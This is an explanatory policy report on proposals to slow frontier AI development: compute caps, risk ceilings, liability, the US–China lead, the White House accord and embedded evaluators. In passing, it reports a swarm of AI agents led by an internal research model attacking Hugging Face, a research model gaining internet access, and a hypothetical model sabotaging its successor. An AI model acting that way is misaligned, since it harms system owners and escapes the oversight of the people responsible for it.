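SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would impose a waiting period and a cap on research compute from April 2027, but it doesn't yet specify the length of the wait or the size of the cap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but found a serious loophole. The limits don't cover models trained with 10²⁵ calculations or fewer. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold may be better than a large one from several months earlier, so a lab could obey the waiting period and lose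 little. Labs might also leave the research to start-ups that the bill doesn't cover. And the bill requires no independent check of the labs' compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

### A ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project's last option is the one it considers best in principle. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each lab was to cause an irreversible disaster, and the lab would have to stay below a limit, for example 1 per cent a month. The figure comes from the scenario that Gan used, in which strict regulation lowers the total risk to 40 per cent, a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Spreading that over 18 months and three labs gives

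0.511 / (18 × 3) = 0.0095

or a little under 1 per cent a month for each lab. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, as a year's delay would, each lab's share would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

A limit of 1 per cent a month permits far more risk than other industries do. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure for each hour of flight. One per cent a month is about one in 73,000 an hour, nearly 14,000 times as high, for a disaster that could kill far more people than any plane crash. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and thinks that even 1 per cent might be very hard to achieve. Gan's result about risk ceilings applies here too, because no policy can keep risk under the limit if safety research turns out to be too unproductive.

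A risk ceiling has the advantage of rewarding a lab for whatever makes its work safer. If a lab catches a model trying to sabotage its successor, a limit on chips only makes the lab continue more slowly, while a risk ceiling gives it a reason to switch the model off. The ceiling also lets a lab speed up when it can show that doing so is safe.

But assessors would need to see almost everything, including the lab's plans and its preparations for a training run that goes wrong, and then forecast an event that has never happened. A lab could game the rule by pressuring the assessors, or by reducing risk this month while neglecting research that would help in three years. A government could also press them to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is the same for every lab, so an official who wanted to favour one would have to ignore a number that other people could check. That makes the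 compute rule, though cruder, safer under an incompetent or hostile government.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would let evaluators work inside it, as supervisors do at some banks, and check its training methods as well as its finished models. Then labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help because some such agreements raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

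Anthropic committed itself to the first step. A promise of access is weaker than a law, though, since a company can withdraw its invitation when the findings become inconvenient, while bank examiners have a legal right to enter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all. On 30 November Amodei agreed that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

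1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers must examine each model, and the government can block its release, its internal use or its training.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit prevents full automation of AI research, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model can help to improve future ones.
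5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Michael Parekh (2026) explains in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the fifth would work through capability thresholds. A lab could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The second principle goes further than Amodei did in June, when he compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wanted the government to be able to block their deployment. That power might not cover an internal research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Power over training would cover such a model, but it would also give officials much more control over a company, so Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions.

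In the June essay, Amodei also asked for faster approval of new medicines, which typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. He would accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and trials once the simulations prove reliable. Regulating frontier models more strictly and their medical uses less strictly is consistent if the worst dangers come from the models themselves.

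Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Both are far shorter than nine months. If each model could build the next in a month, a 14-day wait would increase the time between models by about half, and a 90-day wait would quadruple it. Amodei rejects a full pause, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

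### An international inspectorate or a ban on data centres

In early 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested two international institutions for AI. One was a shared research centre for the most advanced AI, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, and the other was a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. Inspectors at such a body would need common standards. A standards body can write technical rules faster than a legislature and revise them as models change, but a lab can ignore those rules unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it to follow them.

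In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building AI data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. This would be the easiest rule to check, because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but it would also be among the least precise. Labs could keep training on the chips they already had, put newer chips in existing buildings or build abroad. Better training methods would also keep improving the most advanced models, though more slowly. Hospitals and schools would compete with the labs for a limited supply of chips, so the ban could slow the adoption of AI as much as it slows progress in capabilities.

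### Making labs pay for accidents

Liability can slow a lab without any official setting a speed. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a lab $30 million and halves a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The testing prevents $50 million of damage on average, so a lab that had to pay for the accident would run the tests, while one that expected to pay nothing would release the model immediately.

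The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds what the lab can pay. If the same lab were worth only $4 billion, it could lose no more than that, so the month of testing would save it just $20 million and the lab would skip the test. After a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to sue in, and victims don't always sue after smaller accidents either. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that Hugging Face had agreed to a takeover by Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, and thought a lawsuit over the break-in was now unlikely. Compulsory insurance would help because a lab would pay for its risks in advance, whether or not anyone sued.

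In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Both men think liability is necessary but can't ensure safety alone. The arithmetic supports this view for the accidents that worry them most.

### Speeding up protection

*Differential technological development* means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they guard against. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. His version included slowing dangerous technologies, but many supporters now mainly emphasize speeding up protective ones. A government might pay for vaccine factories, sensors that detect new viruses in sewage, or repairs to old software. This spending doesn't require inspecting labs or persuading rivals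 to stop, and it is useful even if the danger never comes.

Vitalik Buterin proposed a version of this idea, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He prefers protections that don't require an authority to decide who is trustworthy. Cleaner indoor air, for example, protects everyone in the building, while a surveillance system protects people only if those who run it behave well. This approach does more than most forms of steering to answer the accelerationists' worry about who would have the power to slow AI down.

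The main objection is that protective and dangerous technologies are often the same. Anthropic says it recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, largely with its own models. Attackers can use a model with the same abilities to find flaws to exploit. Research that teaches a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. The AI Futures Project's rule about publishing safety work is one attempt to avoid this problem.

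Some technologies are easier to classify. An air filter is of little use to an attacker, and a hospital that can work without its computers poses no threat. The objection therefore applies much more to subsidies for AI research than to preparations outside the labs. But those preparations can't do much about a model that escapes its developers' control, and they may come too late if capabilities advance quickly.

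The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, combines the two approaches. It would identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a lab crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff into safety, society's defences or new uses for existing models. This would slow the dangerous research and speed up useful work.

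Buterin also came to want a way to slow AI if necessary. In January 2025 he proposed trying liability first and, if that proved too weak, building large AI chips that would work only with weekly authorisation from several international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The authorisation would cover every such chip or none, so nobody could use it to switch off a single rival. The scheme would work only if manufacturers had built the control into the chips years before anyone needed it.

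## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Most of these rules would bind labs in only one country, and the American labs' strongest rivals are Chinese. If American labs slow down by more than their lead, Chinese labs that keep going will overtake them. Amodei accepts that this limits how far they can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Amodei fears that even if those projects kept control of their AI, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

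President Trump and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, treat the danger of losing the lead to China as a decisive reason for the government not to slow AI down. Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump's instinct in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But the objection only counts against slowdowns that are longer than the lead, and people often apply it more broadly. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who said that different AI laws in each state would "only slow us down" in the race with China. A law that makes a lab publish its safety procedures might delay a model by a few days, which matters little if the lead is several months.

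### How large is the lead?

Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. They are often cheaper than American models, and by some measures just as capable. In April 2026, Chinese models made up four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Their low price partly explains this. The China researcher Kyle Chan told Congress the same month that American models were still clearly ahead in mathematics, coding and long tasks, and that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind.

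Asia Society puts the US lead over China at two or three months, down from 12–14 months. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that it was four to eight months. Comparisons of public models may understate the lead, because labs also have stronger unreleased models.

The AI Futures Project also estimated that if American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would take about a year to catch up, because they would have no new American work to copy. They would be making four to eight months' worth of progress in 12 months, which is a third to two-thirds of their current pace. So the estimate assumes that copying provides the rest, which is also a third to two-thirds.

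American labs could also spread the slowdown over a longer period. If they ran at half speed, and Chinese labs lost half as much speed as they would if American labs stopped completely, the lead would last about two years. Either way, the Americans would use up their whole lead to delay their own progress by about 12 months, the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is compute, where the lead is much wider than in models. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, Parrack estimates that the American lab's research is about 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's research speed with less than 30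 per cent of its own compute. With 57 per cent, it would have twice the Chinese lab's compute and work about 1.4 times as fast, and it could use the rest for safety, security and customers.

This calculation leaves out copying, which helps the follower more than the leader. Also, by Asia Society's estimate, the American lead shrank even though the United States had far more compute at the time. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. If he is right, the past is a poor guide, but nobody has yet seen the advantage work as he describes. China might also pool its chips in a single national project while American labs stay divided, but if four American labs split the country's compute evenly, each would still have more than twice as much as all of China.

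### Would Chinese labs slow down too?

A lab can copy a rival through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Whether or not the practice is ethical, Chinese labs can't use it to copy American models that haven't been built.

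Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models. *America First*, an August 2026 newsletter post, calls for someone to work out that share for each foreign release. Until someone does, the one-year lead that the AI Futures Project expects is a guess. The lead might last only as long as the raw gap of four to eight months, so a government that wanted to be sure of staying ahead would plan on four months.

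The same post suggests that American labs could slow their public releases without slowing their internal progress as much. That would protect the lead by giving rivals less to distil. But it would do little about the danger from internal models, one of which led the attack on Hugging Face.

Copying also makes racing less attractive. If Chinese labs stay a few months behind the leaders, American labs that go faster speed up Chinese labs too. Theft could close the gap even faster. Frontier labs can't yet keep out a determined government, and Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take it overnight. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks improving security quickly while slowing capabilities could leave the United States further ahead by the time AI surpasses humans. That would work only if the labs used the time gained by slowing down to improve security.

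### Can chip controls lengthen the lead?

Amodei wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to these products the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that stopping both distillation and evasion of export controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would be enough for the slowdown Amodei proposes.

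Asia Society objects that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's forecast, though it doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since Chinese labs might have caught up completely without them. Chan told Congress that a shortage of compute still constrains Chinese labs, which have responded by finding ways to use less of it. The controls probably slow Chinese labs, but a lead of one or two years would require much better enforcement and an end to most distillation. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

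A larger lead could give Americans time to be careful, but it could also make China feel that it must act soon. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or attack American interests before the advantage became permanent.

### Does anyone win a race to a system nobody controls?

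Bauschard also points out a tension in Amodei's essay, in which he warns that AI might escape human control but treats Chinese AI as a weapon the Chinese state would control. If both countries are likely to lose control of the AI they build, neither gains much by building it first.

That is a good argument for slowing down together, but a poor one for the United States slowing by more than its lead, because an uncontrolled system would be just as dangerous if a Chinese lab built it. A slowdown within that lead can reduce the risk by giving the first lab to reach a dangerous level of capability more time to prepare, while a longer one would mostly change which country takes the risk.

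It also isn't clear that China has the same goal. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care and government, and are not aiming for AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a similar strategy of staying a year or two behind in models while moving ahead in robots, drones and other applications. If that strategy works, the country with the best model may not be the stronger one. Slowing American AI research would then do less damage than opponents of a slowdown assume, provided that hospitals, factories and the armed forces remained free to adopt existing models.

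The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. This is a useful safeguard, but American officials would have to notice in time. They can test the models that Chinese labs publish, but a secret project might give no warning.

### What did China say?

Chinese officials responded to the September 2026 calls for a slowdown by attacking Amodei's plans for China, and said much less about whether AI should slow down. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", which the headline of TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* changed to "Cold War tactic". The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony".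 *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry treated one executive's essay as if it were White House policy.

The complaint still has some merit. Amodei wants China to cooperate on pacing eventually but wants to restrict its access to chips in the meantime. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like on those terms. The United States could offer to sell chips in return for inspections, but that would give up some of the lead Amodei wants to protect.

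There are signs that China might be willing to talk, though none of them commits it to slowing down. The head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. President Xi urged at the White House on 24 September that AI remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

### What have the two governments agreed?

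Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, and they put very little in writing.

| Meeting | Written down | Said or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing signed | Talks about guardrails for AI |
| Washington, September | A White House fact sheet on a hotline for reporting AI incidents | Xi called for human control, while Trump wanted to leave regulation as it was |
| Shenzhen, November | No published explanation of the understanding on military AI | The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Trump's treasury secretary described an understanding on military AI |

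The May talks between Trump and Xi on AI failed, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the United States and China to discuss losing control of AI and how to pace it. The summit produced a dialogue on AI. It also produced a channel for safety incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the American trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

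After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, it covers how armies use AI, not how fast labs improve it. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the summit (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). His government had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

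The hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, and it would give officials practice in sharing awkward information. But it gives neither side a way to check what the other is training.

### How could each side check the other?

An agreement to slow down would need each country to account for the other's advanced chips and find out quickly what those chips were doing. The AI Futures Project suggests modifying data centres so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. It thinks that without this preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips at first. The two governments would also have to agree on the auditors, who would need to see more than auditors in a purely domestic scheme would.

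A small hidden stock of chips could keep a good deal of research going. If research speed depends on compute as Parrack estimates, a country that hid a tenth of its chips from inspectors and used them for research could continue at about 30 per cent of full speed, even if the rest were shut down.

If an agreement to slow down collapsed, both countries could put all the chips they had accumulated while it lasted into research at once. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" so that neither side could gain from a sudden restart. But an international agreement might provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with a year or so if the United States slowed down alone.

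Fortune (2026) reported that some experts want an AI deal like those that limited nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to those limits while they were still enemies, which is encouraging in one way. But their first agreement to cap long-range missiles, in 1972, covered launchers that each side could count by satellite. Satellite images can also reveal data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties.

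The United States and China also have less time. The 1972 agreement came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, whereas the American lead in AI is probably less than a year. IFP therefore wants the two governments to use their existing dialogue to prepare verification methods now, before they agree on any limits.

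## What happened when AI companies asked for a slower pace?

By early December 2026, AI companies' calls for a slower pace had not visibly slowed AI progress. OpenAI had paused some of its work twice, for less than four weeks in all, and Anthropic had let outside evaluators into its offices. Six companies had signed an agreement with President Trump on safety audits, but the agreement does not limit how fast they develop AI. Critics asked why the companies should have so much say in the matter.

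### A pause that no lab took

The first well-known call for a pause came mostly from outside the leading labs. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the labs refused, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

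No leading lab announced a pause. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their largest models and share safety test results, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

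The signers wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include every important lab. They didn't explain how to verify it, and no government had inspectors who could try. A lab that stopped alone would have fallen behind, and the benefit was unclear because Amodei and others doubted that researchers could learn much from the models of the time.

### What the labs' own employees wanted

Three years later, people inside the labs were asking for a slowdown. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand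 or control the results.

The signers asked Washington to support work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask for a pause or specify a speed, a date or an event that should trigger a slowdown, and they asked nothing of their own employers. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted to ensure that the option to pace AI development would exist later.

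The request was modest enough to be easy to sign, since even people who think AI should go at full speed today may still want a way to slow it down. The signatories included Amodei, four other co-founders of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves, without waiting for the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI more bluntly called for the labs to coordinate to slow down.

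The signers were self-selected, so their number doesn't show what most lab employees think. They also didn't speak for their companies. Meta's chief scientist signed in July, but in September his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Still, the statement made it harder to dismiss worry about speed as limited to outsiders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman, too, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

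### OpenAI stops twice

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). It also slowed the release of a model called Astra after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This was an odd reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

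Axios reported in August that Senator Bernie Sanders had urged the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development and had warned that Congress would act if they didn't.

In its second, broader stop, OpenAI halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also began to require a safety case (a written, evidence-based argument for safety) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release.

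So a frontier lab can pause on its own, even with rivals close behind. But each pause was short, and OpenAI had specific faults to fix. Amodei wants an extra year or two for research with no such obvious end, and a lab that waited that long alone would lose far more than a lab loses in an 11-day pause.

### The September endorsements

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed it within hours. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to build its own successors and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, no better behaved but more capable, might take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Hugging Face swarm's behaviour was real, but his forecast was a guess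 about abilities no lab had yet shown.

OpenAI had moved in the same direction a few days earlier. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who promised to support international rules on when development should "slow or stop", even if they held back the company's own models. Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". He added that competitive pressure on America was no excuse for recklessness.

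Endorsing a joint slowdown requires very little of a company. In the two-lab example, both labs prefer going slowly together to racing together, so each can sincerely say so and still race until the other is bound. The endorsements showed that the leaders saw the problem in much the same way, which a joint rule would need, but they didn't commit anyone to a speed. OpenAI did make one firm promise, to take embedded evaluators as Anthropic had.

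### The White House accord

The government's answer came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted most of the text. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

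1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should also keep models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
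4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the four layers could later become law. It contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of AI development.

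Its best feature is the word "training", which extends the controls to models that a lab never releases.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks welcomed it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and described it as something the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Because the accord didn't address speed, people who disagreed about it could all sign.

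The pact also left out most of the detail. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The first deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December, only partly address this. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold its first board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also don't have to publish the results.

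Gan applied his model of three racing labs to the accord and concluded that better safety checks would not slow the race indirectly. Speeding up would still improve a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize by as much as before, so the lab would have no new reason to hold back. If audits made safety research more productive, the labs would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, cancelling between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement.

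A voluntary pledge on speed would do little better, because in the model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does. Gan's numbers come from an invented scenario, but his argument about the accord assumes only that arriving first is valuable, which few people in the industry would deny.

Gan found that one thing besides a common rule slows the race in his model, which is for every lab to publish its discoveries about capabilities immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all three would slow to the coordinated pace. Real labs publish late and keep their best methods private, and publishing everything would also give their discoveries to foreign rivals. The result is still interesting because supporters of open AI usually defend openness as a way to go faster.

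### Did the pace fall?

The labs kept releasing stronger models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in October. In November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on the 9th, first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Musk, who had endorsed the slowdown in September, predicted on 10 November that his next model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK.

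Releases measure deployment, though, and lag behind companies' decisions. A model released in November was probably well into development before September, so a slowdown in training might not affect products until 2027.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise could come from better choices. But if they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the figures understate the progress. Either way, the automation that Amodei wants to limit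 was still increasing at OpenAI, which says it wants to slow down. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Compute data are less useful for judging what changed after September, partly because labs order chips long before they use them. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The data stop in mid-2026, so the September calls can't have caused this slowdown.

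None of this proves that the calls had no effect. Altman promised progress slower than it otherwise could be, and AI could fit that description and still advance faster than ever. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research presumably slows it somewhat, as OpenAI's new reviews must slow OpenAI. Measuring the effect would require knowing how fast the labs would have gone without these steps, and there is no second set of labs for comparison. Published accounts of how each lab divides its compute would be the best substitute.

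### What can the evaluators see?

Independent evaluation has progressed further than Amodei's other September proposals. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, who have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators.

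Three weeks later, METR published its first results in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about automated research. Its decision to publish that finding suggests that METR was not just trying to please Anthropic.

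METR also tried to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is closely related to whether the pace had fallen. Readers can learn its main conclusions but can't check them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible reason if one fears a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR described much of the hidden evidence as open to several interpretations.

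### Who should decide?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* raised this question five days after Amodei's essay. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that every proposal suits Anthropic, which was then ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had already adopted the tests it wanted the government to impose on others, and Karpf wrote that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

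A common speed limit might also suit Anthropic because if every lab slows down equally, they tend to stay in the same order, which benefits whichever lab is ahead. But every rule benefits somebody, and a rule that helps the leader can help everyone else too, so this is a reason to look closely at the details rather than to reject pacing.

Karpf doubts that evaluators who work beside an AI company's staff can stay independent. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at about $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of that for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which was supposed to check the energy company Enron's books before Enron's fraud came to light in 2001. He thinks bank supervisors avoid this problem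 because the government can threaten banks with heavy fines.

Anthropic's stated policy is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but this doesn't address the job offers. METR's willingness to disagree in public is evidence against Karpf's most pessimistic prediction, though one month is too short to show whether its independence will last. In the November version of his plan, Amodei accepts much of the criticism by proposing to make embedded evaluators a legal requirement.

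According to Karpf, Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, argued that the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. This would need no new law or cooperation from the labs, but it would need officials who want to use those powers. It also works mainly after something has gone wrong.

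Sacks distrusts Anthropic for nearly opposite reasons. In October 2025 he accused it on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups. Amodei replied that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer for small companies, but it doesn't help a large rival that is a few months behind, and a limit on the pace of AI development would apply to such rivals too.

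Khan and Sacks both want the law to make companies pay for damage, but they disagree about whether officials should also act before any damage occurs. Amodei wants both liability and early action. An agreement among the companies alone might not be legal, because rivals who agree to hold back better products can look like a cartel. Amodei would also let American states go further than a federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let Congress override state rules on frontier AI only where the federal law covers exactly the same issues. A lab might then face limits on its pace from several states at once, but Congress could not cancel them all with one weak law.

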